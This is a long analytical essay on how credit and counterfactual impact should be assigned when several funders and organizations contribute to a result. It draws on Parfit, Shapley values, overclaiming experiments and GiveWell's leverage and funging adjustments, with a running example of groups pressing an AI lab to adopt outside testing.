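Parfit's own rule has trouble with redundancy. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so he added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, an act that benefits nobody by itself can be the right thing to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

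Nonprofit A and campaign group B are in this position in version 2, where neither made the difference alone but together they can claim 120 units.

Specifying who belongs to the set is harder. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with it. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. Taken literally, this rule strangely excludes A and B in version 2, because the insiders could have prevented the change on their own and so are the smallest group. The rule gives a sensible answer only if we take the insiders' work as given and ask who supplied the outside reason that the executives needed. Parfit noticed a related difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four to save the miners. The five save the miners together,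 but no single group of them is the smallest.

The part of Parfit's discussion most useful to a funder is about groups that are too large, meaning they would achieve as much with fewer members. In his example, people pour pints of water into a cart that holds a thousand pints and will carry the water to wounded men in a desert. Someone who arrives with another pint and sees that the cart is full has no reason to pour it in. The earlier donors still acted well, because they had no reason to expect an extra pint. Likewise, in version 2, a funder who knows that B will succeed has no reason to pay for A.

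Parfit later gave up the claim about sets of acts in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He now thought it was enough to judge each person by what they had reason to expect. If neither gunman knew about the other, each acted wrongly because each was trying to kill someone. This also works for A and B. If B had a 50% chance of failing when A began, A's expected impact was 60 units, even though its actual impact was zero.

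Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that one can keep the idea of sets without holding that merely taking part matters. An act belongs to the relevant set because of its causal connection to the result, such as a tendency to produce it. On this account, A has a better claim to credit than an organization that only added its logo to a joint letter, since A's demonstration could have persuaded the executives by itself. That is a reason to respect A's work, but it doesn't make another grant to A more useful while B is sure to succeed.

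### When the others have already committed

Sempere used an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah to argue for the Shapley value, but the same example can also support an argument against it. Two donors, Alice and Bob, can fund project P together or projects Q and R separately. The table below gives the total for each combination, assuming that P yields nothing if it gets only half its money.

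| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

Alice's share is 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q, so comparing shares favors the plan with the higher total. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment under Sempere's essay. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to P, Alice can create 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she still compares her shares of 7.5 and 10, she will fund Q and create 5 fewer units than she could have.

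Ord added that a decision can be fixed before anyone has acted on it. If Alice knows that Bob loves P for family reasons and will certainly give to it, she should support P too. Ord suggested calculating Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live", meaning they could change, and treating everyone else's choices as part of the circumstances.

A funder could make the same mistake in the running example. In version 1, if the insiders and B have already committed, a grant that lets A take part adds all 120 units. A's share is only 40, so a funder who went by shares would prefer Project R, which yields 100.

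Someone replied to Ord that this was a misuse of the Shapley value, because a correct calculation would never treat a settled payment as still open. The reply is fair. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only player, and her Shapley value is 15 for P and 10 for Q. But with one player, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact, so the corrected calculation agrees with the rule Ord preferred, at least whenever everyone else has committed.

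#### Funders who meet again

Another reply is that the other parties' commitments are rarely final. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim argues that large funders deal with each other year after year and adjust their budgets in response, so none of them can assume it decides last.

Manheim's example is GiveWell's analysis of crowding out, or funging. GiveWell considered whether its grants would lead the Global Fund or the President's Malaria Initiative, two large public funders of malaria work, to spend less. If so, it would not count the part of its money that replaced their spending as having made a difference. Manheim thinks this encourages funders to maneuver other people's money into a project, when they should be working out together how to do the most good.

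Manheim also describes three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. The three teams' figures add to 37.5%, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. If every funder relied on the 12.5%, they might all refuse to pay for a vaccine that was well worth having.

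A commenter replied that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams will certainly go ahead. If their funders are also having doubts, each team's chance of making the difference is higher, and it reaches 50% for a team working alone. The commenter then supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net benefit is 2 units with one team, 2 with two, and 1 with three. The third team adds 1 unit of expected value and costs 2, so it should stay out. Yet if all three take part, each team's Shapley share of the net benefit is a third of a unit. A team that goes ahead whenever its share is positive will therefore join, which lowers the net benefit from 2 units to 1.

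Another participant objected that a team should compare its share with what it could achieve elsewhere, not with zero. That comparison would help if the team had a good alternative, but the third attempt is wasteful even if the team has none. Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool", but still thought that telling funders to estimate counterfactuals better would not teach them how to cooperate.

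#### Testing the replies on Alice and Bob

Shah's example shows what Manheim was worried about. If neither donor has paid yet and each is sure the other will choose P, both correctly choose P and together get 15 units instead of 20.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending the counterfactual view, considers a similar case in which four people can save 100 lives together or 50 each on their own. It argues that each person has to consider how the others would react. If the other three would also work alone once one person left, leaving results in 200 lives saved instead of 100. If they would attempt the group rescue regardless, it would fail and the person who left would save only 50, so joining is better.

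The essay concludes that every apparent counterexample disappears once we think carefully about what would happen. This is right about each person's choice, but the group can still fall short. If all four people are sure that the others will join regardless, each is correct to join, and the group saves 100 lives instead of 200.

Parfit discussed this structure in his 1988 draft, using a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, and thought that sensible people would usually solve it. If both people know the table and want the best result, the unique best outcome is the obvious one to aim for, and each can expect the other to aim for it. He added that even someone who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option should aim for the best outcome.

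Shah's figures support this. If Bob is equally likely to choose P or R, Alice can expect a total of 12.5 units from giving to P and 15 from giving to Q. More generally, if *q* is the probability that Bob gives to P, she can expect 10 + 5*q* units from P and 20 − 10*q* from Q, so P is the better choice only if *q* is above two thirds. To choose, Alice needs to estimate what Bob will do, but she doesn't need to know either donor's share of the credit.

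Manheim's point applies when the choice repeats every year. Suppose Bob always pays for P early, and Alice always completes it because 15 units is more than 10. Bob has no reason to change, and they get 15 units a year. If Alice refuses once and funds Q, they lose 5 units that year. If this persuades Bob to switch to R, they gain an extra 5 units in every later year. With four more years to come, refusing is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-four chance of persuading Bob. If he gives to P for family reasons, the chance is close to zero and she should keep completing it. She could also try to persuade him by phone, which would lose them less than 5 units.

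Parfit and Ord showed that a funder who ranks projects by its own share of credit can choose the worse one, even if every figure is correct. Sempere and Manheim showed that funders who each take the others' plans as fixed can all choose correctly and still get a poor result together. Funders can deal with both problems by looking for the plan with the highest total impact and asking whether the others would go along with it. If they would not, each funder should do what adds most given what the others will do, counting any effect on the others' later decisions.

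### Rewarding work afterwards

The 2026 essay criticizes the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child when the child's mother also had to use the bed net. One reader replied that Wenar was asking how to assign credit, and that Parfit's argument was about how to decide. This distinction would have prevented much of the dispute. A donor can correctly believe that the child would have died without the donation and still accept a modest share of the credit.

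The two questions are hard to separate when credit is worth money. Suppose a prize fund pays rescuers for each life saved, in proportion to their shares of credit. When all four helpers are necessary, the one who could help elsewhere is paid for 25 lives by joining and 50 by leaving. If that helper uses the rule for rewards to decide what to do, 50 fewer lives are saved. Buyers of certificates of impact could create the same incentive.

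The fund could use the fuller value table, which pays this rescuer for 62.5 lives if they join and so removes the incentive to leave. But each of the other three is then paid for only 12.5 lives, although all four did the same thing and were equally necessary. A payment that attracts people with good alternatives is different from a fair reward for what they did. A fund that wants to attract people and reward them fairly may need to pay them for giving up their alternatives and divide the prize separately.

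#### Is praise a fixed quantity?

Unlike a prize, praise may not have to be divided. Parfit rejected the idea that people share out a fixed quantity of blame, since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of one. If the same is true of praise, A and B could both deserve full praise for their work on outside testing, whatever their shares of the 120 units.

Nolan (2023), in *Charitable Matching and Moral Credit*, shows why this can't be the whole answer. Anandi and Boris each give $100 to the same charity. They might give independently, or Anandi might offer to match the next $100 donation and Boris might take up the offer. The charity gets $200 either way, but with matching, both donors tend to feel they deserve some credit for the other's money, without taking any less credit for their own.

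Counterfactual impact doesn't settle how to divide credit. If Anandi and Boris each give $100 and would have done so regardless of the other, each has an impact of $100. If neither would have given without the other, each has an impact of $200. Boris's impact is therefore higher when Anandi is less willing to give. Nolan finds it hard to see why two people who needed prompting should deserve more credit than two who would have given regardless. The Shapley value credits each of them with $100 in both cases, which seems a better answer here.

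Nolan then imagines a charity called the Charity Multiplier, where every donor promises to match every other donor. If 101 people give $100 each, each can claim $10,000 in matching donations, although the charity receives only $10,100 in all. Nolan thinks an administrative trick like this can't create so much moral credit, but doesn't find a principle that rules it out and still allows extra credit for ordinary matching.

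Part of the explanation may be psychological. Nolan suggests that we readily take credit for good actions we influenced, but seldom think about how much of the credit for our own actions belongs to people who influenced us. The same puzzle arises where morality hardly matters, for instance when people help pay for a film to come out sooner and like the idea of someone matching their money. Nolan therefore suspects that the confusion is about how much each cause contributes to a result, and that it carries over to our judgments of moral credit.

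Our judgments about Parfit's gunmen and Nolan's donors are compatible if we separate praise or blame for what people tried to do from claims about how much they achieved. Each gunman deserves full blame because each tried to kill someone. Anandi and Boris can both deserve warm thanks for their generosity, but the total is still $200, not $400. Similarly, a funder can fully praise both A and B and still refuse to record 240 units for a change worth 120.

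Nolan concedes that matching makes sense when a project is all or nothing, such as a medical operation that is no use half-finished. Version 1 is such a project. Since neither grant achieves anything alone, two foundations considering grants to A and B could reasonably each pledge money on condition that the other does too, so that neither wastes its money. But each could also report that its pledge unlocked the other's, and the same 120 units could then appear in both annual reports.

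## Why organizations' own estimates exceed the whole

When two foundations unlock each other's grants, the amounts they report can add up to more than the whole without either making a mistake. If a funder asks the insiders, nonprofit A, and campaign group B what percentage of the work each did, their answers will probably also add up to more than 100%, but here at least one must be wrong. Psychologists call this second case overclaiming.

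### The experiments

In a classic study, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to household activities such as shopping and making breakfast. The two spouses' shares added up to 103% on average, a small excess, according to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017). A more likely reason than vanity is that people notice and remember their own actions more easily than other people's, since spouses also claimed too large a share of starting arguments and messing up the house. Ross and Sicoly also found overclaiming among academics, and other researchers have found it in sports teams and fundraising.

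Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, tested whether people claim less credit when they think about their partners. They wrote to 484 people who had written journal articles with three to six authors each, and 197 replied. They asked some people to estimate only their own share of the work. The others first listed their coauthors, thought about what each had contributed, and gave everyone a share. To compare articles, the researchers multiplied each claim by the number of authors, so 30% of a four-author article counted as 120%. The average was 140% for people who considered only themselves and 123% for people who considered their coauthors.

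The original paper warns against comparing the 140% with 100%, though Schroeder's article treats it as the sum of the authors' claims. Almost half of the first authors replied but only a tenth of the fourth authors did, and first authors had probably done more of the work. Adding up the average claims for each author position is fairer. Among people who considered only themselves, first authors claimed an average of 60%, second authors 38% and third authors 30%, which makes 128% before counting any fourth author. Among those who considered their coauthors, the same sum is 114%. The excess is probably real, although authors who had done unusually much may have been more willing to reply.

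In another of their experiments, 101 Harvard students each recalled a group project and listed either three or ten things they had contributed. Those who listed three claimed more of the work, averaging 164% on the same index, compared with 135% for those who listed ten. People can easily think of three examples, and they seem to take that ease as a sign that they did a lot.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, studied whether overclaiming grows with the size of the group. In all four of their studies it did:

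| Participants | Groups | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Authors from the 2006 study who considered only themselves | Three to six authors | 205% with three authors, 261% with six |
| 699 MBA students | Study groups | Over 140% in groups of eight or more |
| 339 visitors to a Chicago museum | Teams of three or six | 104% with three people, 114% with six |
| 1,962 members of an online panel | Groups they remembered | 141% in small groups, 171% in large ones |

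The museum experiment is the most convincing because the researchers assigned visitors to teams at random and each person's handgrip counted their squeezes, so there was a correct answer and little pride at stake. The MBA students also had nothing to gain from overclaiming, according to Medical Xpress' *I'd like to thank... myself* (2016). The figures for authors are the weakest, because they rest on what first authors claimed and only 17 of the 197 respondents had written articles with five or six authors.

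Large totals can come from small individual errors. If eight group members claim 140% between them, the average claim is 17.5% instead of 12.5%. In all four studies, people claimed less when they considered the other members, though the total sometimes still exceeded 100%.

### From people to organizations

None of these experiments studied an organization writing an annual report. An organization has records, and a colleague or board member may question an inflated figure. But its staff all attended the same meetings and missed those held elsewhere, so they may confirm each other's impressions.

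*Competing national memories of World War II* (Roediger, Abel and colleagues, 2019) comes a little closer to the case of organizations, because its 1,338 respondents, from 11 countries, were judging their own group. When people from eight Allied countries estimated their own country's contribution to the victory, the national averages added up to 309%. The researchers then asked everyone to divide 100% among those eight countries and "other countries". Each person's answers now had to total 100%, but the shares that people gave their own countries still added up to 191%. A funder who asks A and B each to divide 100% among all the contributors could therefore get two answers that each total 100% but contradict each other.

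An evaluator can't tell from such a total who is exaggerating. In the second exercise, Russians gave the Soviet Union 64%, while people from the other ten countries gave it 20% on average. Yet if deaths are a fair measure of contribution, the Soviet Union did contribute a large share. An evaluator who automatically reduces the largest claim may therefore be reducing the most accurate one.

The survey is also a limited guide to organizations. Its respondents were private citizens recalling events they had mostly learned about at school. Roediger and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate small percentages even when their own group isn't involved, which may explain part of the excess in large groups.

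Outside groups that try to influence a lab may resemble the managers in a set of word-search experiments that Schroeder describes. Some teams had a manager, who in the simplest version could encourage and coordinate the others but didn't look for words. Other teams had an observer who only watched. Afterwards, each person estimated how many words the team would have found without them. The managers thought their teams would have done significantly worse, but teams with managers found roughly as many words as teams with observers.

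The managers favored themselves even when estimating their counterfactual impact, so asking for that estimate instead of a percentage doesn't prevent the bias. A campaign group may find this estimate especially hard to make because it never sees the meetings where its campaign did or didn't matter. However, a real campaign can affect a company's incentives much more than a few minutes of encouragement can affect the result of a word search.

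### Bias and truthful double counting

Two problems can make the organizations' estimates add up to more than the group achieved. In version 1 of the running example, where every organization's contribution was necessary, even unbiased organizations would report a total of 360 units for a change worth 120.

Suppose the funder asks the three parties for their shares of the work, and they overclaim as much as the three-worker teams in one of the word-search experiments, whose claims added up to about 110%. Their claims would total about 132 units, so bias would add 12 units, compared with the 240 added by truthful double counting. The bias seen in these experiments therefore explains only a small part of the excess when several organizations were all necessary.

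Bias can matter more in version 2, where A and B each have a true impact of zero and the insiders have 120 units. If A saw little of B's campaign, it may believe the lab would have waited another year without A's tests, and so claim 40 units. If B makes the same mistake, the three claims add up to 200 units, and all the extra 80 comes from error.

Reminding A of what B did could correct that error but would not affect the 360 units in version 1. Reminders can also have side effects. In the 2006 study, after thinking about their coauthors, the authors who claimed the most credit were less interested in working with them again than those who claimed less (4.67 against 5.53 on a seven-point scale). The UCLA Anderson Review describes companion research in which considering others' contributions made people's judgments fairer but led them to take more for themselves when they were competing, as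 organizations that apply to the same funders often are.

### Reports written for donors

The psychologists studied people who overclaimed without meaning to. An organization that depends on donations also has a reason to choose the most flattering account, which it can do without writing anything false.

Vague reporting is one way organizations' estimates can add up to more than the whole. Savoie admitted that Charity Science might list "supporting new charities" in a report on its impact without saying what help it gave or how many others were involved. A reader wouldn't be able to tell that the new charity's founders and early donors might count the same success.

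Organizations can also choose which demands to report after they know the results. Suppose B makes ten demands of labs in a year and has no influence, but each demand has an independent 20% chance of being met for unrelated reasons. The probability that at least one is met is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. In most years B could truthfully report that it campaigned for a change and that a lab made it. To judge that report, a donor would need the list of all ten demands, preferably dated before the labs decided.

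The spouses in the 1979 study overclaimed responsibility for bad behavior as well as good, but organizations' annual reports give much less space to failures than to successes. If a group's campaign annoyed executives and delayed outside testing, the group may not know, and it has no reason to investigate.

A total that was correct when the organizations published it can become too high if the lab reverses the change, for example by dropping outside testing after a year. A donor who reads only new reports may never learn that the testing ended.

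Pointing out such errors can be unwelcome. When the World Health Organization employee in Savoie's story reported the inflated death estimates, colleagues and managers mostly dismissed the concern because admitting the mistake would have embarrassed them. Some organizations do volunteer facts that weaken their case, as AIWI did when it disclosed that OpenAI was already revising its policy. Disclosures like this make the rest of a report more believable, but donors have to notice them in order to reward them.

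### Claims that nobody makes

Some contributors claim too much credit, but employees who persuaded a lab's executives may claim none, because they signed confidentiality agreements or want to keep their jobs and their colleagues' trust. Whistleblower laws are meant for people who report dangers or wrongdoing, and don't clearly protect an employee who wants to tell a funder whose argument prevailed in a meeting.

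Outside advisers can be in a similar position. A research group that comments on a draft policy may have promised not to discuss it. Even without such a promise, a group whose influence depends on access may keep quiet, because a lab that reads "we persuaded them to add this clause" in a newsletter might not send it the next draft. A campaign group usually has the opposite incentive, since a visible victory helps it recruit supporters and makes its next threat more credible.

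People can give a contributor more credit simply because they know more about what the contributor did. In the word-search experiments, workers tended to overlook the work of indirect contributors, such as managers. When workers saw video of the managers planning before the game, they gave the managers more credit, though still less than the managers claimed.

As a result, the published claims can be too high in total and still leave out an essential contributor. If the insiders in version 1 make no claim while A and B each report 120 units, the published claims add up to 240, twice the value of the change. If a funder halved both claims to correct this, the total would be right, but A and B would get 60 units each and the insiders none, whereas the Shapley value gives A, B and the insiders 40 each.

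If A has also promised confidentiality, B's claim of 120 units is the only visible one. The visible total then equals the value of the change, so adding up the claims reveals no problem. In version 2, B would be claiming full credit for a change that would have happened without it.

Contributors who can't speak publicly can sometimes tell a funder in private. This fills some gaps in the public record, but it also makes exaggeration easier, because other contributors can't dispute a claim they never see. A group's silence isn't evidence of hidden influence, since many groups that say nothing about a lab's decision had nothing to do with it.

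### Would it help to claim less?

Several organizations told Savoie, or others pointed out for them, that they already tried to avoid inflated totals. One reply noted that The Life You Can Save, which promotes effective giving, takes steps to avoid double counting. The 80,000 Hours commenter, who wrote as "we" on 3 June 2018, said the organization would never assign 100% of the impact to each group involved, and that its usual ceiling of 30% applied to events as well as career changes. The commenter later clarified that the 30% referred to counterfactual impact, not a share of the credit.

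If everyone followed this practice, totals would be much lower. Savoie's five indispensable organizations would together claim at most 150% instead of 500%. In the running example, three claims of 30% would add up to 108 units, which looks reassuringly close to 120.

But if the parties used 30% as a fixed rule, each would wrongly report 36 units in both versions, when A's true impact is 120 in version 1 and zero in version 2. A low claim can also leave out real effects on other organizations. The Founders Pledge evaluator gave the example of the Clean Air Task Force and others, which started campaigns in the 1990s for air pollution rules on coal plants. Those campaigns later attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from Bloomberg, and the evaluator thought that without them, environmental groups might have been working on something much worse. The groups that started them may deserve more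 credit than their early results suggest.

The figure from 80,000 Hours is easier to defend, because the organization can at least ask people what career they would have chosen without its advice. A campaign group can ask a lab what it would have done without the campaign, but the executives may not know, and they have reasons to deny that pressure worked.

An organization that claims less credit also puts itself at a disadvantage unless its competitors do the same. If only A limits its claim to 30% in version 1, it reports 36 units while the insiders and B report 120 each. The total is still 276, and A looks less than a third as useful as B, although the lab would not have adopted outside testing if either had been absent. A also can't count on gaining a reputation for honesty. Schroeder found that groups dislike people who claim too little credit and often suspect their motives.

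## How double counting distorts comparisons of cost-effectiveness

Funders usually divide an organization's claimed impact by what it spent, so when organizations' claims overlap, their ratios include some of the same impact. In version 1 of the running example, the lab needs all three parties, so the insiders, nonprofit A and campaign group B can each truthfully claim 120 units. The table compares those claims with Project R, the unrelated project that one organization runs alone.

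| | Cost | Claimed impact | Claimed impact per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | $1.5 million | 120 | 80 |
| A | $2 million | 120 | 60 |
| B | $0.5 million | 120 | 240 |
| All three, adding the claims | $4 million | 360 | 90 |
| All three, counting the result once | $4 million | 120 | 30 |
| Project R | $2 million | 100 | 50 |

The three parties' combined effort produced 30 units per $1 million, while Project R produces 50. Yet each party looks better than Project R, and when a funder adds up their claims, the whole effort looks nearly twice as good as Project R. This reverses the ranking even though nobody reported anything false.

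### What the funder has to pay for

A can still be a better choice than Project R. The funder in the example has $2 million, enough for either one. If the insiders and B will go ahead whatever the funder does, a grant to A adds 120 units, or 60 per $1 million, compared with Project R's 50. A's own figure is therefore the right one for this decision, even though it is misleading when included in a total.

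If nobody else has committed, the same grant to A achieves nothing, because A can't change the lab's policy alone. The funder would also have to pay for the missing parties, and each one it adds lowers the return.

| What the funder must pay for in version 1 | Cost | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 60 |
| A and B | $2.5 million | 48 |
| A and the insiders | $3.5 million | 34 |
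| All three | $4 million | 30 |

By this measure, Project R comes out ahead once the funder also has to pay for B, even though B is the cheapest of the three. The ratio alone doesn't quite settle the choice, because the larger project also achieves more in total. A funder with $4 million could spend it all on outside testing and get 120 units, or get 100 units from Project R and have $2 million left. Project R is the better choice if the remaining money can produce more than 20 units, which is only 10 per $1 million. Most funders considering a project like R probably have another option that good.

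Commitments are also uncertain. If *p* is the chance that both the insiders and B follow through, a grant to A has an expected impact of 120*p* units, so it beats Project R only if *p* is above about 83%. A's annual report may not help in estimating *p*, even if it describes A's own work accurately.

Dividing the credit first doesn't solve the problem. Each party's Shapley value in version 1 is 40 units, or 20 per $1 million for A, 80 for B and about 27 for the insiders. A funder who ranked organizations by these figures would put B first, although B achieves nothing alone.

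In version 2, where either outside group is enough, A adds nothing if the insiders and B are going ahead. If nobody has committed, the cheapest combination that works is the insiders with B, which costs $2 million and yields 120 units, or 60 per $1 million. The funder would get 20 more units by spending the money on this combination than on Project R.

So a funder with $2 million and no committed partners should choose Project R in version 1 and the insiders with B in version 2. The worse mistake would be to fund the insiders and B in version 1, where they produce nothing. The funder would need to be more than 83% sure that B can do without A before taking that risk.

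### Why the inflation does not cancel out

Double counting distorts rankings because it inflates some figures more than others. If every organization's figures were three times too high, a funder could still rank them correctly. The inflation varies partly because results differ in how many organizations can claim them. Only one organization can claim Project R, so its reported and true figures are both 50 units per $1 million. Another project might also have a true figure of 50 but need ten organizations. If each claims the whole result, their claims add up to 500 units per $1 million. A funder who compares fields by adding up reports will tend to favor those where many groups work on the same result, and lab policy is probably one of them.

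Double counting can reverse a ranking. Savoie's four organizations together spent $2,000 to raise $1,000, or $0.50 per dollar spent, but each reports $2 per dollar because it counts the full $1,000 against only its own spending. Suppose a fifth organization works alone and raises $1.50 per dollar. It would rank below all four, even though it raises three times as much per dollar as they do together.

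Small budgets also distort the ranking. B's figure is four times A's only because B spent a quarter as much. If the third necessary contribution had been a volunteer's letter that cost $5,000, the same calculation would give it 24,000 units per $1 million. Nobody could buy more units at that price, because the lab adopts outside testing only once. An organization with a small budget and a high ratio may be unusually efficient, or it may just have supplied the cheapest of several necessary parts.

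Even without overlapping claims, past averages are an unreliable guide to what more money would do. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) explains its impact estimates using a hypothetical charity that can save 200 lives by spending $1 million on malaria nets in the worst-affected areas, and 250 more by spending another $2 million elsewhere. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. Giving What We Can warns in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* that the multiplier it reports is a historical average and doesn't measure future or marginal returns.

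With a lab policy the difference can be much larger, because the result is often all or nothing. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticize charity assessment for relying on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts, a problem they call marginalism. Version 1 shows how marginal reasoning can fail, because the first $3.5 million, spent on A and the insiders, has no effect and the whole change comes with the last $0.5 million.

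The return also depends on which costs are counted, and organizations often leave out the lab's. Outside testing takes up the lab's staff time and may delay a release. If it costs the lab $1 million a year for three years, the total cost rises from $4 million to $7 million and the return falls from 30 units per $1 million to about 17. An outside funder might instead subtract the insiders' $1.5 million from the original $4 million, reasoning that the lab pays their salaries anyway, and report a return of 48 units per $1 million. All three figures describe the same success, so a funder can't compare two organizations' ratios without knowing whose costs each one counted.

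### When one grant sets off other spending

A commenter under Savoie's post gave an example of how other people's costs can change the right decision. One group spends $6 on research into charities, and another spends $6 on outreach that uses the research. Together they raise $10, and neither could raise anything without the other.

A donor who funds the outreach and takes the research as given spends $6 to get $10 of value, while a donor who funds both spends $12 for the same $10. The commenter thought a donor should fund the outreach if the research will happen anyway, and that a donor large enough to cover both should consider the combined cost. But if the research group will go ahead only when it knows somebody will promote its work, spending $6 on outreach causes another $6 of spending on research. In that case, the commenter advised funding neither.

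One reply was that this depends on where the second $6 comes from. If the research group raises it from someone who would otherwise have wasted it, the first donor has still moved $10 to good charities at no real loss. If it comes from someone who would have given the $6 to those same charities, the charities gain only $4, and the first donor would have done better to give to them directly. If the research group takes it from another project worth $9, the gain is $1.

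#### Leverage

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) calls this influence on other people's spending "leverage" and works through it with an imaginary charity. The charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Otherwise the government would have spent its money on something that saved 250. Over the years GiveWell has used three ways of working out the cost per life:

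| Method | When GiveWell used it | Calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally | 2011 | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10 |
| Discount the government's costs by half, because its alternative was half as effective | 2014 to 2016 | $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | Since late 2017 | $5,000 / 750 | $6.67 |

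GiveWell thinks the last method best reflects what the charity changed. The method seems right for a donor deciding whether to support the charity, but it doesn't prevent double counting. Suppose the pills would have gone to waste without the government. The government can then do the same calculation, crediting its own $5,000 with 1,000 lives and subtracting the 250 it gave up. The charity and the government would each report 750 lives, for a total of 1,500, although the pills saved only 1,000.

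Applying the method to version 1 shows that a funder who counts everyone's costs assumes the others' money would have been equally productive elsewhere. Suppose that the insiders and B will join only if A does, and that their $2 million would otherwise have produced *y* units. A grant to A then adds (120 − *y*) / 2 units per $1 million. If *y* is zero, the grant adds 60 units per $1 million. The all-costs figure of 30 is correct only if *y* is 60. A beats Project R as long as *y* is below 20. This is the same threshold as for the funder with $4 million, because the loss is what the other $2 million could have done instead, whoever owns it.

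An analyst can treat the lab's costs the same way. If the lab would have spent the $3 million on making its models more capable, a funder who cares only about safety might see no loss in diverting that money.

Changing how costs are counted can reorder a ranking of charities even when nobody learns anything new about them. When GiveWell stopped counting all costs equally, its estimate of cost-effectiveness fell by 20% for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies nets. The estimate doubled for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, mostly because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs of the programs it supported. SCI's estimated cost-effectiveness relative to AMF therefore rose by a factor of 2.5.

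#### Funging

AMF fared worse in the comparison because of funging, the displacement of money that others would have supplied anyway. GiveWell looked at net distributions that AMF had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had funded some of them. It estimated a 40% chance that a marginal distribution would go unfunded without AMF, compared with 70% for a malaria medicine program run by another charity, Malaria Consortium. GiveWell was highly uncertain about both numbers.

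If a second foundation would have paid for A's work on outside testing, the first foundation's $2 million frees the second to spend $2 million on something else and adds no testing. If that other spending is worth 30 units, the first grant achieved 15 units per $1 million, although A can still correctly report 60 for its own work.

GiveWell's largest grant to date, approved in May 2026, shows how large the correction for double counting can be. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the $276 million will let AMF buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or $3 per net. But GiveWell credits the grant with only about 46 million additional nets, at about $6 each, because the Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets itself. GiveWell now expects the Global Fund to spend about the same amount on delivery alone.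 If AMF counts every net it buys and the Global Fund counts every net it pays to deliver, many of the same nets will be counted twice.

GiveWell had unusually good evidence about what the Global Fund would have done. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria funding, so it could not simply have paid for the whole country. Even so, GiveWell says it doesn't know how other funders will respond to a grant this large, and that they might cut their own commitments. Nobody has published a rule comparable to the 10% limit for how funders would react if A lost its grant.

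The correction is often smaller. For a 2025 net campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* grant page lists no adjustment for leverage and an 11% reduction for funging (range 4% to 22%). These figures depend heavily on judgment. GiveWell admitted in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* that it had not investigated enough how its decisions affect other funders.

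### Two programs that protect the same child

Overlap can also make the total too low. AMF's nets and Malaria Consortium's medicine both prevent malaria, and a child may receive both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reduces a child's risk of dying by 75%, whether or not the child has the other. A child with both has 6.25% of the original risk (a quarter of a quarter), so the two together remove 93.75%.

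If each charity compares its work with no protection at all, each claims 75%, and the total is an impossible 150%. If each assumes that the other has already protected the child, each claims only the remaining 18.75%, and the total is 37.5%. The claims add up to the correct total of 93.75% if one charity claims 75% and the other 18.75%, or if each claims the average of the two, which is its Shapley value.

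For these children, the choice of baseline changes a charity's cost-effectiveness by a factor of four. The difference between the two charities is much smaller. GiveWell estimates, from its grants between 2022 and 2024, that saving a life costs about $4,000 with Malaria Consortium's medicine and $5,500 with AMF's nets. If enough children received both, the assumption about which came first could decide which charity looked more cost-effective.

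The 18.75% is the right figure for a donor deciding whether to add medicine where nets are already in use, but not for one deciding whether to pay for the whole package. Safety measures at a lab can overlap in the same way, since outside testers and the lab's own evaluators may catch the same dangerous capability. If each group counts everything it found, the total includes these shared discoveries twice, but it omits them if each group counts only what the other would have missed.

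### Two donors and one funding gap

If two foundations are each willing to cover A's whole $2 million, neither one's grant makes a difference to A, because the other would have paid. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope the other pays first. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a real case of this.

A donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total that season, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell directed $1 million less to SCI from other donors because of the gift, SCI would still end up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had said nothing and waited until the end of the season to give, SCI would have received $7.3 million.

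GiveWell settled on the midpoint, $6.8 million. It felt that using all of the information would antagonize the donor and discourage people from sharing their plans, while using none of it would be unfair to its other readers. One reader suggested giving each side influence in proportion to its money, which would have set the target at $6.53 million.

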